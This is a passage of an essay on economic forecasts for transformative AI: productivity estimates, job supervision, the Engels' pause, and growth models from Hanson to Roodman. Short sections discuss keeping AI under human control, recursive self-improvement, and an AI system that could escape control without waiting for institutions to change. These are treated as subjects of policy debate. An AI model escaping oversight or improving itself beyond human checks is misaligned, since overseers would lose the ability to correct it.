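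The estimate therefore reflects what someone could reasonably expect from the first widely used chatbots. Different inputs change the answer a great deal. If AI affected 40% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the same formula would give 12% over ten years, or about 1.1% a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes how the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other inputs and reached a very different result from Acemoglu's.

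The formula counts only savings on tasks, so changing its inputs would not settle the disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse. Their forecast depends almost entirely on AI speeding up invention, which the formula has no term for.

Acemoglu's forecast has changed little since. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, he estimates that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. He now puts more weight on how hard it is to make AI reliable enough for a whole job and to fit it into an organisation. His example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that recognised speech with 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing from it for twenty years because of company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

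In October 2026, Acemoglu wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities", in posts that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. But he worries that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence", which pursues goals on its own but lacks the general, well-adapted judgement that people usually mean by intelligence.

Other economists take a middle position, though they expect much more from the technology than he does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that AI's abilities are already exploding, and cite as evidence OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable expectation.

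### From doing the work to supervising it

Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. He expects a change in what counts as a job similar to the one that came with industrialisation. A farmer of 1700 would hardly have recognised what a factory worker did all day in 1900 as work.

Narayanan begins by distinguishing tasks from jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, urged hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Forecasters still expected the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that the reason is some particular skill that AI still lacks. A job may involve more than the tasks anyone could list for it.

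Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, apply this to software engineering, the occupation where AI has advanced furthest. They describe the work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that works for its users. AI has shrunk the middle layer, but they argue that better models will not remove the other two. They also argue that if software has few legal barriers and still has not had mass layoffs, most other professions are probably even safer.

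Their evidence includes layoff notices in New York State, which in March 2025 began asking companies whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies fill in these forms themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI tends to slow hiring more than it causes dismissals. Slower hiring would not show up on the forms.

Supervision is also central to their view of safety. They think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, by limiting what the systems can access and checking what they do. In the 2025 guide they wrote that this did not seem "particularly hard", but many alignment researchers would disagree.

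Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence would leave people helpless, because people can do far more with good tools, including AI, than without them. They think most tasks are unlike chess, where more computation gives a machine an overwhelming advantage. For example, a trained team with simple software may already forecast elections nearly as well as the data allow.

### Whether AI could do the supervising too

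AI might be able to redesign a factory, train its workers and help persuade a town council to change its rules, none of which an electric motor could do. Steps like these slowed the adoption of every earlier technology, but if AI could do this work, they would speed up as AI improved. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, asks why AI shouldn't be able to do anything a person can, "including manage other AIs". Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any work AI still couldn't do, then train the next model on the recordings.

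New companies could also avoid the slow reorganisation that old ones need. American manufacturers got the full benefit of unit drive largely by building new plants, and a firm that relied on AI from its first day would have no old practices to change. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes the resulting expectation that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, rather than over decades as electricity did.

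AI already speeds up the development of AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If this trend continued, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help.

Narayanan answered in September 2026 that automating tasks falls far short of automating progress. Many software teams already have AI write almost all their code, he argued, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. People can hand a task to AI once they can specify it well enough, but they still have to do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to write down. He expects people to remain the bottleneck and welcomes this, because people can still correct a process that has to wait for them.

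This reply combines a prediction with a recommendation. People may remain in the process because AI cannot replace their judgement, or because companies and governments insist on it. In the second case, a company that removed its human checks might move faster than its rivals, and competition would push them to follow. Narayanan sees this danger and proposes that governments directly regulate fully autonomous self-improvement, which he thinks could break the balance.

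He and Kapoor have made more allowance for this possibility over time. In their 2025 guide, they explained that they had barely discussed self-improvement because, in their view, the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, where better design cannot remove them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve it. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was presenting the framework as correct "unless and until" there is such a break, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement as well as the bottlenecks. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

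External obstacles protect better against sudden unemployment than against sudden harm. A hospital has to rewrite its procedures before AI can change how it treats patients, but a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital's computers does not. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes this point about misuse and answers it with a separate argument for resilience, in which many institutions strengthen their own defences so that safety does not depend on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. An AI system that escaped human control would not have to wait for institutions to change either, so someone who accepts their whole argument about slow diffusion still needs another reason to think that people would stay in charge.

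## The view that the historical comparison misleads

People who expect explosive growth and people who expect slow diffusion both judge AI by earlier technologies, but they disagree about which one it most resembles. Other critics object to judging AI this way at all, some because they think the comparison makes AI look too familiar and others because they think it makes AI look too important. Some economic historians add that the gains from the Industrial Revolution took decades to reach many of the people who lived through it, a delay that a single measure of the revolution's size leaves out.

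### Stories that end well

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that most historical analogies follow one pattern. People start out uncertain, look to the past for help and come away with a story that ends well. They rarely state the ending, which Tooze thinks makes it more consoling. For example, people who warn of a new fascism are invoking a movement that lost, and people who compare AI with the nuclear arms race are invoking a race that governments managed. Tooze doubts that people would use these stories so lightly if they ended in nightmares. He adds that people talk more about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima.

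Calling AI "another industrial revolution" can reassure readers in rich countries, because they know the first one turned out well for people like them. Makrehchi (2025) makes this reassurance explicit in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. He reviews events from the invention of writing to the internet and concludes that disruptive shifts "eventually became governable", though he also warns that AI carries extreme risks. In his account, states and markets absorbed the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. But disease and conquest killed most of the people then living in the Americas, and the states and markets that recovered were largely not theirs.

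Past transitions seem to have ended well partly because people can look back only on those that somebody survived. Their history would contain no human extinction whether such transitions are safe or humanity has been lucky. The historical record is therefore very weak evidence about dangers that could kill everyone or permanently put people out of power. It is better evidence about unemployment or unrest, because it includes societies that coped badly with them.

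Tooze worries most that people will miss what is new. In *AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project* (2026), a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, he points out that a government ran the Manhattan Project, whereas AI grew out of private companies that made search engines and sold advertising, and its main figures are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest. He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Anyone who planned an AI slowdown from the nuclear precedent alone might forget the investors who would lose money.

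The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar complaint in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory. He distrusts articles that claim AI is nothing new because it is just like some earlier thing. Electronic computers replaced the people who did calculations for a living, but this was a tiny part of how the machines changed work.

Tooze supports his pattern with a handful of examples, and much of the debate about AI does not fit it. Karnofsky and the economists who signed "We Must Act Now" used the Industrial Revolution to alarm people. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies and found that many treat the nuclear age as a warning. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would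 make American dominance permanent. So a comparison can alarm people as easily as console them, depending on which part of the history the speaker tells.

Tooze himself considers the reply that a consoling story can rally people to a fight they might win. He thinks this is fair, but that telling such a story means underestimating both the danger and its novelty.

### Comparison as persuasion

Other critics suspect that people call AI revolutionary to win attention, money or deference. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, collected 55 analogies for AI, including "fourth industrial revolution" and "the new electricity", and described how such phrases influence investors, researchers, lawmakers and judges. In the early 2000s, for example, the phrase "computer on wheels" may have helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its own. The effects can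 be modest. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher law enforcement more often than those who read about it as a "virus", but most in both groups favoured it.

In the United States, the most popular comparisons have been with wars and races. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a national commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, which warned in 2021 that the country was unprepared for Chinese competition. The commission called for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that in 2024 another commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that this language makes any limit on AI companies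 look unpatriotic, like blocking the Apollo programme. Comparing AI to the industrial revolution is less warlike, but it can also make people reluctant to interfere. Cochrane, for example, wrote that he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and relied on readers to feel that interference would have been a mistake.

If people with a stake in AI are poor judges of its importance, we might do better to ask researchers outside the leading companies. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite sociological work predicting that those closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed. They advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political interest. More than 4,000 AI researchers, most of them at universities and research organisations, answered their survey in the summer of 2024.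 Asked for their biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as close to a normal technology. Their survey question cannot support that conclusion, because a researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which is certain. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and their answers predate the far more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

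A financial interest is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Tooze writes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks, people immediately suspected them of wanting regulations that would protect their companies' position. The executives might want that and still be right about the danger. Some members of Schmidt's commission stood to gain from its advice, but AI did become far more capable over the next five years.

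Almost everyone who knows the subject has a stake in it. Safety researchers depend on grants from people who think AI is dangerous, and professors who have called AI overrated have reputations to defend. Discounting all their views equally would not help answer the question. It is more useful to look for evidence anyone can check, such as how many firms use AI and what has happened to wages.

### The Engels' pause

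Even people who agree about the size of the Industrial Revolution disagree about how soon ordinary workers gained from it. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the delay in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

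Allen thinks the delay was part of how industrial growth worked. New machinery made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Owners reinvested much of their profit in machines and factories. Until about the middle of the century, the economy had too little capital to make full use of the new technology, so profits rose while wages lagged. Once investment caught up, wages rose along with productivity. Other historians give more weight to bad luck and bad policy, such as poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs that kept food expensive.

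Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output and prices, and found a smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and the buying power of workers' earnings by 27%. Adjusting wages instead for the prices of everything Britain produced gives a rise of 40%, nearly as much as output. The two wage figures differ because Britain made a great deal of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, while workers spent much of their pay on food.

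Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell to 49% by the 1840s. Crafts puts it at 59% in 1840, close to the 61% of 1770. On Crafts's figures, the share going to profits still grew, but mainly at the expense of landowners rather than workers.

Historians have also proposed much higher wage estimates. *Unreal Wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) objects that earlier studies calculated yearly incomes from daily wages without knowing how many days people worked, and instead uses the pay of men hired by the year. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks workers gained even more. The table compares the estimates for 1780 to 1840, with Crafts' figure for output in the last three rows.

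| Source of the wage estimate | Rise in real wages | Rise in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 12% | 46% |
| Crafts | 21% | 38% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 38% |
| Clark | 47% | 38% |

The pause lasted about sixty years on Allen's figures and never happened on Clark's. Crafts accepts that living standards lagged, especially after 1820, but finds that most of the gap had closed by 1850. If "pause" refers to labour's share of income, he thinks it fits the late eighteenth century better, when that share fell by less and for less time than in Allen's account. He sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage estimates. In the estimate from yearly contracts, some of the extra income came from working more days.

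Crafts stresses that the economy as a whole grew slowly at first. In the fifty years to 1820, output per worker rose by only 16% and real earnings by 12%. The population was also growing by more than 1% a year. He estimates that growth on that scale would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so even a small rise was a good result. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* uses similar productivity figures to argue that there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture, and that talk of a pause encourages needless gloom about AI.

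An average can look acceptable while some people lose their livelihoods. Britain had about 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780. Spinning machines then made yarn plentiful, which created more work for weavers, and by 1820 there were 240,000 of them. Their weekly pay, not adjusted for inflation, rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. A weaver in 1805 who judged machines by his own experience would have expected them to keep raising his pay.

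The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the distributional objection. Industrialisation was a disaster for some trades and brought the average British worker only small gains for about two generations, although it later made almost everyone in Britain richer. Muehlhauser's charts cover three thousand years, so those sixty years take up about 2% of their width. The British wage figures also leave out people abroad, including the enslaved workers who grew much of the cotton.

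People now use this episode to argue about AI and jobs. In Slugger O'Toole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels’ Pause* (2026), the retired teacher Arnold Carton cited it in reply to a BBC programme that had reassured viewers that the Industrial Revolution brought growth and wealth. Carton quoted Allen's figures of 46% and 12% without mentioning the later revisions.

The word "pause" implies that wages will eventually rise. In Allen's account, they rose because more machines needed more workers to run them. If AI could do nearly all work, more machines might not need more workers, and the British record doesn't show that wages would then recover.

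### Using history to measure, not predict

Maas doubts that people could stop using analogies for AI. Courts, for example, often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools, while people on the other side compared them to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture.

People can learn a lot about AI without historical analogies, by testing models, counting users and tracking wages. But forecasting requires assumptions about how quickly organisations change or how much extra research helps, and the evidence for those assumptions comes from the past. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor's, would be closer to guesses without the records of past research and factory electrification.

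Tooze also uses history this way, comparing the financing of AI with the Manhattan Project to identify what is new about it. Hatz argues more generally that the differences between two cases can be as useful as the similarities. For instance, inspectors can look for radiation from nuclear material, but computer chips do not give off any, so a treaty on AI would need other ways to find them. She also reports that any single precedent is limited as evidence, since there was only one early nuclear age and nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered.

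A comparison can also give a sense of scale without predicting what will happen. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), another issue of Tooze's newsletter, quotes a press report that Americans are spending more on data centres than they spent on canals, railways and the electricity grid combined. The economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of the country's output each year. These figures show the scale of the investment, but not whether the data centres will pay for themselves. Many investors in British railways lost heavily in the 1840s even though the railways were useful for generations.

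That comparison is fairly safe because both sides are sums of money. But the full effects of transformative AI have not happened yet, so nobody can measure them against those of steam. Karnofsky's definition avoids this problem by using the earlier revolutions as a threshold that AI may or may not reach.

Listeners may still assume that the change will turn out well for most people, even if the speaker doesn't say so. Speakers can make this less likely by naming the quantity they mean and the people it describes. For example, "AI could raise output per person as much as industrialization did, but most workers might wait decades for their share" is much harder to mistake for good news than "AI is the next Industrial Revolution".

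## Whether the history of economic growth points to another acceleration

World output now grows by about 3% a year, but for most of history it barely grew at all. People who expect AI to raise growth to 10% or 30% a year can tell sceptics that growth has sped up enormously before. The strength of this reply depends on how growth sped up. If it jumped when people took up farming and again when they built factories, it could jump once more. If it has been accelerating all along as the economy got bigger, we should expect more acceleration, and the steady growth of recent decades is the exception. Or the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off, in which case it is little evidence about growth in the next century.

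Most of this argument concerns total output, which rises when there are more people or when each person produces more. Until about 1800 almost all growth came from more people, so estimates of ancient output depend mostly on estimates of ancient population.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson sees the history of economic growth as a series of jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he took the economic historian Brad DeLong's reconstruction of world output since one million BC, replaced its prehistoric population figures with newer estimates, and looked for a few exponential curves that would fit the result. A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double.

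Three curves fit reasonably well, and Hanson called them hunting, farming and industry:

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 144 times |

Hanson joined the growth curves with a formula that lets one activity either replace or complement another. By his estimates, farming replaced hunting while industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution a smoother change than the shift to farming.

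Hanson assumed that the next change would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 or by 144 gives a new mode in which the world economy doubles every nine to sixteen days. He thought such a change could come within a century, though he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" it. Even a much slower new mode would be brief by historical standards. If output doubled every two years and the mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would last only forty years.

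Two transitions are little evidence for such a forecast, which also depends heavily on how Hanson fits the curves. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he posted in June 1998, three months before the paper's first version, he put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next one at between one month and four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, and one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold a year. The later figure of 6.3 years is a doubling time that the industrial economy was still supposed to be approaching. It has not come close since. At 3% growth a year, output doubles about every 23 years.

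The early data are weak too. In *WEEK 2*, a page for his 2026 course, DeLong told graduate students that his long-run figures were "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

The rival reading explains past growth without jumps. The economist Michael Kremer set it out in a 1993 paper, using the loop between people and ideas that Karnofsky later relied on. In Kremer's model, population grows until it reaches the number that existing technology can feed, so population and total output rise together. Each person has about the same chance of thinking of something useful, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, and a larger economy grows faster.

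A general version of the idea is:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is total output, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant, as in ordinary exponential growth. If b is 1, as in the simplest form of Kremer's model, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles.

Any value of b above zero has a strange consequence, which takes a little calculus to show:

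1. Rearrange the equation so that output is on one side and time on the other: Y^−(1+b) dY = a dt.
2. Integrate from today's output, Y₀, to get Y^−b = Y₀^−b − abt.
3. The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(abY₀^b). The left-hand side can be zero only if Y is infinite.
4. Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate, g₀, output becomes infinite at t = 1/(b × g₀).

With growth of 3% today and b = 0.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or 67 years. The path there looks unremarkable for a long time:

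| Years from now | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 |

The first doubling takes about 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. Because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many would take 67 years in total. That total falls to 33 years if b = 1 and rises to 133 if b = 0.25.

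Nobody expects infinite output, since people have a finite supply of matter and energy to work with, so the equation must stop being true before that date. Roodman (2020) recalls a famous warning in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an article for Open Philanthropy. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population since the birth of Jesus and announced that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. They were joking about the date, which has now passed, but the trend they had found was already near its end. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

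Roodman nevertheless thought the shape of the curve deserved study. He fitted a model of this type to world output over thousands of years, adding random shocks so that growth could be faster or slower by chance. According to the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, an explosion is practically certain under this model, with 2047 as the median year. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, gave a less extreme result from the same model, with an even chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

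Roodman called the 2047 result implausible and noted that a model with a single variable does not fit the steady growth of recent decades well. If the model also tracks natural resources, which an economy can use up, it no longer reaches infinity, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy may be unstable over the long run and could speed up or shrink a great deal. This claim is more modest than "growth will explode" and easier to defend. The equation can describe how growth feeds on itself, but not what would stop it or whether that would happen before or after growth reached 30%.

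### Garfinkel's critique of the ancient record

The value of b has to be estimated from historical data, and Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data cannot support an estimate. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all trace back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

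Better figures might not support the claim either. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data, including radiocarbon dates, which researchers use to estimate regional populations. These data show bursts of growth at different times in different places, and his most reliable datasets are slightly hard to reconcile with steady acceleration. When he estimated b from the usual world population figures up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. With b at 0.5, an economy growing at 3% would reach infinity in 67 years; with b at zero, it never would. Garfinkel put little weight even on this result because he distrusts the underlying figures.

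He had doubts about the model as well. With more recent data for one of its main parameters, it may no longer predict acceleration. It probably also overstates how much invention contributed to growth before 1800. Farmers cleared more land, acquired draught animals and adopted crops from elsewhere, and none of this required a steady flow of new ideas. After 1500, potatoes and maize from the Americas helped populations grow in Europe, Asia and Africa. This lucky accident could easily look like part of a long acceleration.

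Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that a one-time change sped up growth in the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Before then, farming made up most of the economy, energy came from plants and muscles, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. He points to modern countries that stagnated under bad governments and grew quickly once that obstacle was gone. Something similar may have held back the whole premodern world.

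The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. He accepted the criticism of the early data and showed how much the evidence of acceleration depends on them. Suppose world population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth, which is believable without any acceleration.

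Christiano thinks this weakens the case for continuous acceleration but doesn't strengthen the case for jumps. The jumps in Hanson's model come from the same guesswork, or from a general feeling among historians that farming and industry were revolutions. A model with three separate growth rates and two turning points also has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is false. Since 1500, where the figures are less bad, growth rose over several centuries with no single leap. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports something similar. It finds that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend when world output is graphed against doubling time, but it calls this a "very crude analysis", and the early figures have all the problems Garfinkel described.

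Garfinkel answered that a change in how economies grow would take centuries to spread from country to country, so it would not appear as a clean leap in world figures. Christiano had also objected that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies is no reason to expect them all to change together. Garfinkel replied that historians do link them. In Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. But Garfinkel claimed only that the theory of a single transition was about as plausible as the alternative.

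*Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) traces the growth of output per person in north-western Europe after 1700 to a process that began in the fourteenth century, which fits a gradual rise better than a sudden break. In the Yangzi Delta, one of the richest parts of China, output per person alternately grew and declined, and ended at a lower level. This divergence is hard to explain with a model in which growth depends on world population, because world population was the same for both regions.

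Karnofsky thought the outcome of this dispute would change his argument only a little. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he pointed out that if growth has jumped before, it might jump again. He found Hanson's forecast broadly similar to the one from Roodman's curve, though growth might take longer to reach its limits under Hanson's. He conceded that his case would be somewhat weaker, since growth modes need not follow a regular pattern. Two jumps in roughly 10,000 years are not enough to predict whether a third will come this century or sometime in the next fifty centuries.

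### Clancy's test

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) asks how surprising the Industrial Revolution's acceleration was. Clancy uses British output per person, which historians have estimated for each year back to the Middle Ages. It grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then picked up, averaging about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly fifteen times the earlier rate.

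Sceptics often find growth of 20% a year hard to believe because it is so far outside experience. Those who disagree usually reply that people in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as hard to believe, and would have been wrong. They argue that since growth has risen fifteenfold once, it could rise tenfold now.

Clancy thinks the retort overstates the precedent. Ten times the medieval average growth rate is only 0.7%, and the economy fairly often grew that much in a single year at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Someone in 1700 had seen years of growth that fast, even if a bad harvest soon reversed the gains. Today, ten times the long-run average is around 20%, and years like that are much rarer. Hardly anyone in a rich country has lived through one.

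He therefore measures the acceleration in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical distance between one year's growth and the average. The calculation has two steps:

- Divide the rise in British growth, 0.95 percentage points, by the standard deviation of yearly growth in the old economy.
- Multiply the answer by the standard deviation of yearly growth today, and add the result to today's average.

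This gives growth of about 2.8% a year in the most advanced economies. Clancy considers that meaningfully faster than today, but it is far less than a tenfold rise. It is also below the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable to expect, and far below the 10% to 15% they quote from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Clancy is right to distrust the ratio, because when the starting rate is close to zero, a tiny change in it greatly changes the multiple. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts British growth at 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% from 1700 to 1870, less than a fourfold rise. The Bank of England's *How has growth changed over time?* uses DeLong's world figures, which show growth of 0.01% a year for nearly three thousand years before 1750. The 2% growth of a modern rich country is 200 times that. The change in percentage points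 depends much less on the starting rate. On Clancy's figures, growth rose by 0.95 points, and adding this to today's 2% would give about 3%, close to his own answer.

But the standard deviation is a doubtful measure too. Output in medieval England swung from year to year largely because of weather, disease and war. These swings reflect how much harvests could vary, and very little about how fast people could improve their tools. If the weather had been calmer, Clancy's method would make the same Industrial Revolution look larger, and the equivalent jump today would be larger as well. Broadberry's research also suggests that Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy shrank less often, so the smaller swings were part of the change that the old swings are supposed to measure.

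The method also leaves out how long the growth lasted. A year of 1% growth would not have surprised anyone in 1700, but two centuries of it would have. Over two hundred years, output per person rises by 15% at 0.07% a year and more than sevenfold at 1.02%. Comparing averages over several decades would account for duration better than comparing single years, though it might not produce a much higher figure for today, since growth in the United States has also been remarkably steady over long periods.

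So Clancy's test counts against only the argument that people should accept a tenfold acceleration because a larger one has already happened. It does not set a limit on what AI could do, because that would require knowing what caused the earlier rise and whether AI could cause another. *Explosive growth from substitution* suggests that growth may have taken off when new technology let people produce more without needing more land. If AI let people produce more without needing more labour, the size of past swings in growth would be a poor guide to the result.

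Researchers also disagree about what an "Industrial Revolution-like" change would mean in numbers. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) models the climate and the economy in such a scenario, using growth per person of 4.1% a year by 2100, against 1.8% without AI. The phrase can thus mean 2.8%, 4.1% or, if one multiplies today's 2% by fifteen, 30%.

### The last 150 years or the last million

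*Macrohistory in Six Facts*, by the economist Basil Halperin (November 2026), shows two graphs. In the first, output per person in the United States grows by about 2% a year for 150 years. The Great Depression interrupts the trend temporarily, but running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all leave it unchanged. The second graph shows that the time world output takes to double has fallen over the past million years, from about 100,000 years to a few decades. Halperin writes that what to expect next depends on the answer to the question "which prior do you want to anchor to?" A prior is the estimate a person starts with before looking at the evidence about a particular case.

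People who start from the first graph will need strong evidence to believe that AI can accelerate growth when electricity did not, while those who start from the second will find another acceleration fairly natural. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also leaves open which trend should count for more.

But the two graphs measure different things. One shows output per person in the leading economy, and the other shows total world output, which also reflects population growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains how both trends can be real. The feedback loop between people and ideas sped up growth for most of history, until families began having fewer children as they grew richer. This change, called the demographic transition, broke the loop.

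Davidson adds that ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs an ever larger number of people looking for them. The theory can therefore explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and why growth in rich countries has not risen since about 1880, so nobody has to pick one graph and ignore the other. But it is hard to test, because the evidence for the ancient period rests on the population figures that Garfinkel criticised.

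Growth held steady at 2% a year for those 150 years, when only people could do research, and many important inventions failed to raise it. That record is good evidence about another invention of that kind, but weaker evidence about AI that could do the research itself, if such AI arrives.

History therefore shows that a large acceleration is possible. On every reading of the record, the growth rate has changed by a large factor at least once, and no law holds it at 2%. Christiano, who defended the accelerating curve against Garfinkel, concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from it, but thought even that was a big step away from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. None of these models supplies a credible date or probability. Roodman's gives a median of 2047, but it relies on population figures that may be off by a factor of two. Hanson's gives a jump within a century, based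 on only two earlier jumps. Someone who gives explosive growth almost no chance because they believe growth has always been about 2% is wrong about the history and should start from a higher probability. How much higher depends on whether AI can replace the extra people who once kept the feedback loop going, and we can't learn that from records of past growth.

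## Whether automating work and research would make growth explode

Economists usually treat labour as the one important input that investment can't produce. A profitable company can order more machines, but it has to hire from a population that grows slowly. If AI could replace workers and researchers, companies could add labour by investing too, and most standard growth models then give growth rates far above today's 2% or 3% a year. The dispute is mainly about the work that would still need people. If the rest of the economy can't do without that work, it could hold growth back however good the machines become.

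### How replacing workers could speed up growth

Suppose a bakery has five bakers. A second oven helps a lot and a tenth hardly at all, because nobody is free to use it. For the same reason, an economy with a fixed number of workers cannot keep growing just by adding machines. But if machines could also do the baking, twice as many machines would make twice as much bread. Total output, Y, would be proportional to the stock of machines, K:

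Y = A × K

A is the yearly output from each dollar of machinery. If people invest a share s of output in new machines, and a share d of the old ones wears out each year, the economy grows at a steady rate:

growth rate = s × A − d

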